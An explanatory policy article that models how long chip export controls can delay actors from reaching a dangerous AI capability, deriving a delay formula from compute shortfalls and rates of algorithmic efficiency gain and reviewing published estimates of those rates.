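# How long chip controls can delay a dangerous AI capability, and what the delay is worth

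## Why can chip controls delay a dangerous capability but not prevent it?

Chip controls are laws that restrict who may buy or rent the specialised processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. The United States has the most extensive controls, and China is their main target. Controls can delay the day when a rival state, a company or a criminal group obtains an AI system able to do serious harm, for instance by coaching a novice through making a pathogen. They cannot prevent it permanently, because the computing power needed to build a system of the same ability falls each year and eventually becomes too small for any authority to police.

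### Compute, and why it is easier to control than code

Compute means processing power. Engineers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic on numbers with decimal points. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical ingredients of an AI model, and it takes skilled people to combine them.

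AI models need computing power for both training and use. In training, chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips. Running one copy of a finished model, which specialists call inference, takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen. A company that serves many users at once still needs a lot of computing power for inference, which Amazon's cloud business has put at 90 per cent of its workload. But someone with bad intentions who already has the model's file can skip training and needs only enough chips to run a copy.

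Governments try to control chips because data, algorithms and trained models are all information, which anyone can easily copy once it is public. Taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. A chip is easier to control because it is a physical object in one place at a time. Whoever holds it can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and while one customer uses it another cannot.

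Chips are also easy to count. Their makers publish how fast they are, so analysts can express any collection of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with the same rated performance. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. Based on figures from Sastry and colleagues, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Very few companies can make such chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones.

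All of this holds much less well for small numbers of chips than for chips in bulk. A handful of processors draws no more power than a few household appliances. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but still recommend exempting small-scale computing. They also warn that gaming chips, for which the US rules made exceptions, are becoming powerful enough for the uses the controls were meant to block. The enforceable threshold is the smallest amount of compute that an authority can in practice detect and restrict, and it lies somewhere between a desktop computer and a warehouse full of chips. Chip controls neither delay nor prevent a capability that someone can build with less compute than that.

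### The same ability for less compute

Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) collect these cases in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and build a small model based on them.

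The model has two steps. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on how good the hardware is. Operations then yield performance, at a rate that depends on how good the algorithms are. If *i* is the investment and *p* the performance, then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. Both functions rise over time, as chips do more per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Two things follow. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less and less money, so more people can afford it, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. At the same time a fixed budget buys more and more performance, which they call the performance effect. The first lets the laggards in. The second keeps the biggest spenders in front, because the improvement that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets the leader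 train a better one.

Chip controls restrict access to hardware. A denied buyer pays more for each operation or cannot get enough of them at any price. But better algorithms are knowledge, which spreads through published papers, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery, so an actor cut off from new chips keeps getting more out of the chips it has.

The separation is less clean than in the formula. Researchers with plenty of compute can run more experiments, so an actor short of chips may also be slower to find better methods. The leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Both factors further delay the denied actor from reaching the capability, but neither stops the compute requirement from falling.

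Chip controls could in principle keep a dangerous capability from small actors indefinitely if every method of producing it required a minimum amount of compute well above the enforceable threshold. Pilz and colleagues assume only that efficiency rises, without specifying how fast or how far. But they cite reductions in required compute of 90 and 99 per cent within a few years, which give a government little reason to count on the decline stopping before the requirement falls below the threshold.

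### Frontier goals and fixed-capability goals

Whether the falling compute requirement matters depends on what the controls are for. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Toner's examples of a fixed capability are guiding a beginner through an attack on the American power grid and through making smallpox at home. The compute needed for the frontier rises every year, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

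Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep misusable AI away from terrorists permanently, partly by tracking where advanced chips go. The proposal is modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and Toner considers what would have happened to that regime if bomb-making had progressed the way AI has, with a small weapon needing less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors would have an easy time at first, because large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants are conspicuous. Later they would have to watch smaller and smaller quantities, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would grow more intrusive each year and catch less. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, which is a large part of why controlling it has been feasible.

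Toner argues that chip controls are "useless" for stopping anyone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (a GPU is the type of chip most AI runs on), but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. That is surely right about the basement, but a dangerous capability first appears in one of the giant clusters, where controls do have an effect, and takes some time to become possible on a few chips. Toner favours limited measures to extend this period, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer, so that society can see the danger coming and prepare. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, likewise treats restricting irresponsible actors' access to compute as a way for governments to "buy time".

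A country can keep its lead in AI over every rival and still suffer an attack made with a weaker model. If the performance effect keeps the leaders ahead, they will always have better models than the attackers to use for defence, which could make it seem unimportant when attackers reach a fixed level of capability. Toner accepts this argument up to a point, and it has some force in cybersecurity, since a stronger model may find and close security holes before a weaker one exploits them. Defence looks harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

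### Delay and lag

Lag and delay are easy to confuse. Lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it, from all causes. Delay is how much longer the follower takes with the controls than it would without them.

Suppose a leading laboratory reaches some capability in January and a rival reaches it twelve months later. Suppose also that the rival would have needed until September even if it had been free to buy all the chips it could afford, because it had less money, fewer experienced engineers and no access to the leader's unpublished methods. Then the controls account for four months of the twelve-month lag, and crediting them with the whole year would overstate their effect threefold.

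The other eight months in that example are plausible. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Most developers could not have afforded that increase even with no restrictions on chip sales. Pilz and colleagues also list the difficulty of making very large clusters work together, top companies' ability to attract the best researchers, and the custom chips that firms such as Google design for themselves.

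People can roughly measure lag by comparing when two models reach the same score. Delay has to be estimated, because it depends on what would have happened without the controls. Treating lag as delay can make the controls look more or less effective than they are. For example, a follower only three months behind might look like proof that the controls are failing, even though it would have been level or ahead without them.

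### Who is being denied

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how a capability spreads with three actors. A large investor in compute gets it first, a secondary actor with a moderate budget gets it next, and an individual or small collective gets it last. The actors a government might want to hold back span much the same range. They run from a rival state and its largest companies, through a mid-sized company that is perhaps more careless than malicious, to a small criminal or terrorist group.

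The same control produces these three very different delays. The table illustrates this with invented round numbers. In this example, the leader needs 100,000 chips for a training run of fixed length, the number needed then falls tenfold every two years, and compute is the only constraint.

| Denied actor | Chips without controls | Chips with controls | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2 years | 2 years |
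| Mid-sized company in that state | 1,000 | 500 | 4.6 years | 7 months |
| Small criminal group | 10 | 10 | 8 years | none |

The delay that controls cause depends on the compute shortfall, the factor by which they cut the compute an actor could otherwise have used. Controls cut the state's compute tenfold and the company's twofold, but they don't reduce the group's. They therefore cause all of the state's wait, which is the shortest of the three, and none of the group's, which is the longest.

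Those numbers reflect different circumstances. The state has the money and the engineers but lacks the chips. It also has the most ways around the controls. It can use chips it bought earlier, smuggle in more, build its own factories or steal a finished model, and it can pool scattered chips for one priority project. The company could not afford a giant cluster even without controls. If it has its headquarters in a denied country, controls make chips scarcer and more expensive, and it may have to wait while the national champions get theirs first. If it is in a country the controls do not cover, they may not affect it at all.

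Chip controls don't restrict the criminal group directly, because it would never have ordered ten thousand data-centre chips. It waits until the capability needs little enough computing power for hardware it can buy in a shop, or until somebody else releases a capable model for anyone to download, which could happen years earlier. Controls can delay the group indirectly if the first such release would have come from a company in the denied state, because delaying that company also delays the release. If an American company would have released one first, the controls don't change when the group gets the capability.

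### What US controls cover in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in those places, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that, for chips such as Nvidia's H200, officials decide applications from China case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, is subject to separate China-wide controls, described in Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*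 (2025). Restrictions on chipmaking equipment extend to foreign manufacturers that use American technology. The most important of these is the Dutch firm ASML, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The newest controls cover remote access. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule added licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. In early December, Congress was close to barring sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, as Faisal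 reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

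## How is the delay calculated?

The rival state in the earlier example had a tenth of the chips it needed, so it had to wait two years for the requirement to fall tenfold. The general formula uses the same reasoning and three quantities:

- *k* is the compute shortfall that controls cause, which was 10 for that state.
- *g* is the factor by which the compute needed for the capability falls each year through algorithmic progress. If *g* is 3, a training run next year needs a third of the compute it needs today.
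- *h* is the factor by which the actor's own compute grows each year. If *h* is 1 it stays the same, and if *h* is 2 it doubles.

### Deriving the formula

Let *R* be the compute that the capability needs today, and *A* the compute that the actor would have today without controls. After *t* years the capability needs only *R*/*g*ᵗ, while the actor has *A* × *h*ᵗ. The actor reaches the capability when the two are equal, which means that

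(*g* × *h*)ᵗ = *R*/*A*

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives the wait without controls:

*t* = ln(*R*/*A*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

Controls divide *A* by *k*, so the wait becomes ln(*kR*/*A*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*). The delay is the second wait minus the first. Since ln(*kR*/*A*) equals ln *k* + ln(*R*/*A*), most of it cancels:

**delay = ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *h*)**

The formula no longer contains *R* or *A*, so it gives the delay even though nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen.

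A cut in compute causes the full delay only if the actor would have had to wait even without controls. An actor that already has more compute than it needs can lose the surplus without being delayed. If it has five times what it needs, a fivefold cut causes no delay. A tenfold cut leaves it with half of what it needs, so the shortfall is only a factor of 2, and at *g* = 3 and *h* = 1 the delay is about eight months instead of 25.

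### Worked examples

With a tenfold shortfall and no growth in the actor's compute, the delay is 2.1 years if *g* is 3, one year if *g* is 10, and about seven months if *g* is 60. The table gives the delay in months for other shortfalls and for an actor whose compute doubles every year.

| Shortfall *k* | *g* = 3, *h* = 1 | *g* = 10, *h* = 1 | *g* = 60, *h* = 1 | *g* = 3, *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
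| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 25 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 24 | 13 | 31 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on how states could check each other's compliance, gives a real-world example of the first column. At *g* = 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

The columns differ so much because estimates of *g* vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60. At *g* = 60, controls would need a shortfall of more than 5,000 to cause the same delay as a shortfall of 10 at *g* = 3.

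Growth in the actor's compute also shortens the delay. With *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, a tenfold shortfall delays the actor by 1.3 years instead of 2.1. Leading companies' compute has lately grown faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A denied actor that managed to triple its compute every year would make up a tenfold shortfall in about a year.

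The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute shortfall, so doubling the delay means squaring the shortfall. If cutting an actor's compute tenfold delays it by 25 months, a 50-month delay requires a hundredfold cut. Each further halving of the actor's compute adds the same eight months but is harder to achieve, because the authorities have to find and stop an ever larger share of the remaining chips.

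This makes very strict controls sensitive to leaks. An actor held to 1 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have faces a hundredfold shortfall. If smuggling raises its compute to 10 per cent, the delay is halved, even though the controls still block 90 per cent of the chips.

The same formula gives the lag if *k* is how many times more compute the leader has than the follower. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. That matches the formula for *g* between about 3 and 10 when the follower's compute is constant. This estimate of the lag would also be the delay only if, without controls, the follower would have had as much compute as the leader.

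### When controls also slow growth

Chip controls rarely take away chips that an actor already has. They mostly stop it from buying new ones, so its compute grows more slowly as well as being smaller. Let *h*′ be the yearly growth factor with controls, and suppose that without them the actor would start with 1/*G* of the compute it needs. Then

**delay = ln(*kG*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*′) − ln *G* / (ln *g* + ln *h*)**

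The first term is the wait with controls and the second is the wait without them.

For example, suppose that without controls an actor would start with a tenth of the compute it needs and double its compute every year. If *g* is 3, it waits 1.3 years. Now suppose controls cut its starting compute fivefold and slow its growth to a factor of 1.3 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an actor with a fixed budget gets about this much growth from improving hardware. The wait rises to 2.9 years, so the delay is 1.6 years. If the controls only cut its starting compute, the delay would be 0.9 years.

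In this version, the delay now depends on the starting point. If the actor would have had only a hundredth of the compute it needs, the same controls delay it by 2.0 years, because the effect of slower growth accumulates for longer. Controls on new chips therefore cause longer delays for capabilities that are far out of an actor's reach than for those it has nearly attained.

Even an actor that never added another chip would face only a limited delay. In the example with a tenth of the compute, the delay would be 2.3 years, provided the actor's existing chips kept working and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

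### Scharre's projection

In March 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a detailed projection of this kind in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. He considered an actor that could never buy AI chips better than those of 2020, the year Nvidia released its A100. US officials had said by then that they expected the performance threshold for banned chips to stay fixed as chips improved.

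The projection assumes that controls work perfectly, with no smuggling and no progress in Chinese chipmaking. The restricted actor can make up for its older chips by paying for more of them and running them longer. Everyone else gets twice as much compute per dollar every 2.1 years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every 8.4 months, and the restricted actor has full access to these improvements. The cost of training a frontier model starts at $50 million in 2022 (Epoch's estimate for GPT-4) and doubles every 9.7 months.

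On these assumptions, the restricted actor's training costs exceed an unrestricted company's by the factor by which chips have improved since 2020. That factor is about two in 2022, nearly four in 2024 and ten in 2027. A frontier model that costs an unrestricted company $1.5 billion to train in 2026 would at first cost the restricted actor more than $10 billion. Better algorithms would then reduce the cost to around $50 million by 2030, in Scharre's figures. Scharre concluded that restricted actors would soon be unable to afford frontier models, but could train equivalents of earlier frontier models "only two to three years behind the frontier".

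The $50 million figure looks too low. If the cost halves every 8.4 months, it falls about fiftyfold in four years, to roughly $200 million for the restricted actor. Reaching $50 million would also require four years of hardware improvements, which the projection is supposed to exclude. The mistake does not affect the estimate of two to three years, which depends only on how long algorithmic improvements take to cancel the penalty.

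The formula gives the same answer. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, *g* is about 2.7. With a tenfold penalty and no growth in compute, the delay is ln 10 / ln 2.7, or 2.3 years. The delay is 2.0 years for a frontier model of 2026 and 3.0 years for one of 2029. Each year that the controls last adds about four months, because the penalty doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic progress cancels a doubling in 8.4 months. In an example about regulatory thresholds, Scharre also estimates that a hundredfold gap would take about five years to close. That is twice the delay for a tenfold gap, as the squaring rule predicts.

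"Two to three years behind the frontier" is a lag. It equals the delay caused by the controls for an actor with enough money to match the leader if it could buy the same chips. Under the same assumptions, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget in 2027 trails the frontier by 4.7 years with the controls. Without them, it would trail by 1.7 years, because it would benefit from cheaper computing as well as better algorithms. The controls therefore delay it by about 2.9 years, longer than they delay the richer actor.

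The threshold has since risen, because exporters can now get licences to sell China the H200. This has greatly narrowed the gap between the best chip they can export and the best one on sale in the United States. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the remaining gap in performance per chip at 2.57-fold. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, better algorithms would make up for that gap in about 11 months. This would be the delay only if Chinese buyers could get as many H200s as they wanted.

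A lag of two or three years also doesn't measure how much worse the follower's models are in the meantime, which matters if the aim is to keep a rival behind the frontier. The research brief *AI* (2026), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson in which one developer spends a constant $1,000 on training while another starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more each year. The gap in how well the two developers' models predict text grows at first and then shrinks, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. The researchers allow that a small advantage could still be decisive in direct competition between AI systems.

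### Engineering limits

Ten old chips are not as good as one new chip with ten times the performance, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training and larger numbers of them are harder to coordinate. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the early export rules, also had slower connections between chips. Longer training runs make researchers wait longer to learn from each one. Scharre left these problems out of the projection and thought that it probably understates the difficulty, so the true delay could be longer.

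A restricted actor can also shorten the delay by running its chips for longer, which the basic formula ignores. Suppose that a training run takes three months with enough chips, that the actor has a tenth as many, and that *g* is 3. The actor could start at once and train for 30 months, or wait 25 months for the compute requirement to fall tenfold and then train for three. The quickest option is to wait about 11 months for better algorithms and then train for about 11 more. The actor would then have its model after 22 months, 19 months later than without controls, whereas the formula gives a delay of 25 months.

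### Compute for experiments

The formula treats a capability as the product of one training run, but most research compute goes to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs used 9.6 per cent of this compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax.

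This doesn't affect the delay if a follower needs the same proportion of experiments as the leader and the compute needed for both falls at the same rate. A follower that can learn from the leader which ideas work may need fewer experiments, which would shorten its delay. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm it.

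If a shortage of compute for experiments also slows an actor's search for better algorithms, controls reduce *g* as well as *h*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the extreme case, in which compute is the only input to algorithmic research. The long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. In the earlier example, where controls slow growth from a factor of 2 to 1.3, *g* would fall from 3 to about 1.5 and the delay would rise from 1.6 to 4.5 years.

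That is much too long for an actor that can read other people's papers and hire their staff, but it shows how much the estimated delay depends on whether *g* is the same for everyone. Research is less sensitive to compute in other models. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling an AI developer's research compute only doubles its pace of progress at a given level of capability, so a tenfold cut in compute slows progress to about a third of its former speed.

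Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and counts how many would have been possible under various limits on compute. It concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), finding that the largest advances brought little benefit at small scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50, but only in large models. Three techniques that work at any scale together cut it by a factor of 3.5 when the team tested them on a small model.

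A simple count of improvements probably makes controls look too weak, because it counts the transformer the same as a minor improvement. But a denied actor doesn't have to invent the transformer again. The actor's more lasting problem is that some methods save less compute in smaller training runs, so it may know all the leader's algorithms and still not get the full benefit of *g*.

### Copying

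The formula gives the time until an actor can train its own model. It does not apply to an actor that steals a finished model or downloads a released one.

A developer can make up part of a compute shortfall by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold shortfall several-fold but does not eliminate it. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, a tenfold shortfall would become a 3.3-fold one, and the delay at *g* = 3 would fall from 25 months to 13. The developer would still have to do a training run, which takes perhaps three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

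### Concentrating chips in one project

*k* has to describe the compute available to a particular project. Figures for a whole country can be misleading, because even the largest developers use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half.

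A government that cared enough about one project could move chips to it from everything else. Suppose that a country's leading developer normally has a tenth of the national stock, and that controls cut the whole stock tenfold. If the government gave the developer every remaining chip, the developer would have as much compute as before, and the controls would not delay that project. Everyone else who wanted those chips would go without, including companies that need them to serve customers. In practice, the developer would not recover all the compute it had lost, because scattered chips are hard to use together in a single training run. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, likewise argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than individual training runs.

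## How fast does the compute needed for a capability fall?

Estimates of *g* differ widely partly because researchers have measured different things. Some count only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Others include post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The estimates also depend on the period studied and on whether researchers track the best models or those that match an older model with the least compute.

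### From 3 times a year to 60

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or roughly 22,000 over the whole period. The estimate is now historical, because the data end before the first reasoning models and the analysis leaves out post-training.

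Extending the series is difficult because models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, or standard test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. To turn progress on that scale into savings of compute, they assumed that

capability = *s* × ln(training compute) + *b*

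where *s* is how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and they put *s* at 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is *s*, which they could estimate from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 alone gives a *g* of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With error margins, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. They also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9.

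*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) directly measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It uses twelve levels of an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data.

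Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such a rate can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and outscored it. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to a rate of about 40-fold a year.

The compute needed to run a finished model has fallen more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of getting a given benchmark score from a leading model fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of that came from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because anyone can host them, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year. The drop in compute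 needed to run a model affects how many copies an actor can run once it has one, but has little bearing on how soon it could train one.

In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that the total training compute needed for a capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

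| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Delay from a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute of leading models | 6× (1×–50×) | 15 months |
| Scher | Least training compute that matches an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16×–60× | 7–10 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute to run a model, 2024–2025 | 3× | Not a training estimate |
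| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training compute, judged from the literature | 10× (2×–50×) | 12 months (7–40) |

The last column applies the delay formula to an actor whose own compute does not grow.

Scher measures the quantity closest to what matters for chip controls. An actor denied chips needs to match an existing model's capability with as little compute as possible, and can copy whatever the first developer revealed. Scher also counts distilled models, which the *Rosetta Stone* paper tried to exclude. Counting them is right for an actor that can still query the leader's models, but it overstates how fast the compute requirement falls for one that can't.

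### How far to believe the high estimates

Readers of Scher's post raised several objections to the numbers. One suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models look easy to match with less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the critic withdrew the objection.

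The same critic thought the spread of results showed the method was unreliable. The line for one score level falls by a factor of 2 a year, while the line for the level just below it falls by a factor of 30,000, and some lines run through only two or three models. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact figure, but pointed out that even the lower results were mostly above the old estimate of 3. The data support this, since the compute needed fell at least tenfold a year for nine of the twelve levels and by less than a factor of 3 for only one.

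Scher conceded more about benchmarks. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may match an older one's score without matching its ability. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a small model that equals a larger one on multiple-choice science questions may still be much worse at guiding a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

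The two sides disagreed longest about reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer. These models score better for the same training compute but use much more compute each time they run, so part of the measured saving is compute moved from training to use. Scher replied that reasoning is an algorithmic advance like any other, and that running costs rarely stop an attacker. In one paper Scher cites, language models wrote working exploits for software flaws at about $24 each. The critic thought running costs do matter for the hardest tasks today's models can do. Scher's argument seems right for a criminal who needs one exploit, but the supply of chips would itself limit a state that wants to run a hundred thousand copies of a model.

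Scher and the critic ended up fairly close in their forecasts of how much less compute it would take, a year later, to match a particular DeepSeek model from September 2025. Scher said 20-fold and the critic said about 13-fold. The *Rosetta Stone* paper had also tried the line-drawing method in an appendix and got a median of 10, but it called the method quite unreliable.

All of these estimates come from observing models that companies chose to build, and few companies disclose how much compute they used. The statistical estimates also tend to assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell whether compute or methods improved their models. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower than an estimate in Ho's earlier work.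 In his review, Ho calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that "several times per year" holds up, because different methods and simple comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a general-knowledge test, which implies a *g* of between 2 and 5.

A *g* of about 10 is a reasonable central value for an actor that can read the literature and use other companies' models, but 3 and 30 are also plausible.

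### Methods that pay off only at large scale

These estimates give the same *g* for everyone, although methods such as the transformer save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another example, with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard design in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

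To look for such effects, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements from the past decade and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90%. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had reported a 22,000-fold gain.

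Scale explained much of the difference. In experiments with transformers and LSTMs, the leading language-model design before transformers, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers. A second change, the discovery that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. All other changes together added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold.

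For a denied actor, this means a lower *g* and a longer delay. A 20-fold gain over eleven years is a factor of 1.3 a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortfall lasts 8.5 years, compared with 3.1 years at a factor of 2.1 a year. But any actor that worries a government can use more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about ten seconds.

More realistically, an actor might have a tenth of the leader's compute. If the gain grows smoothly between the two scales, each tenfold cut in compute reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. The actor would then have gained 1,450-fold over the period instead of 3,360-fold, which lowers its *g* from 2.1 to 1.9 and lengthens its delay from 37 months to 42. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, its *g* would be 1.8 and its delay would rise from 6.2 years to 7.9. Scale dependence therefore adds little to the delay when an actor is only slightly short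 of compute, but considerably more when it has far less than the leader. This makes very strict controls somewhat more worthwhile than the simple formula implies.

The historical *g* is also a poor guide to what a company with a fixed stock of chips can expect, if most of it came from leaders using the same few inventions at ever larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the apparent speed of progress depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A Chinese company that already uses transformers and can't expand its clusters would get the twofold gain once and then have to wait for a new idea.

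This evidence has limits. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes in a review for Epoch AI that the work extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also cover nothing after 2023 and do not test better training data, which may account for most of the gains.

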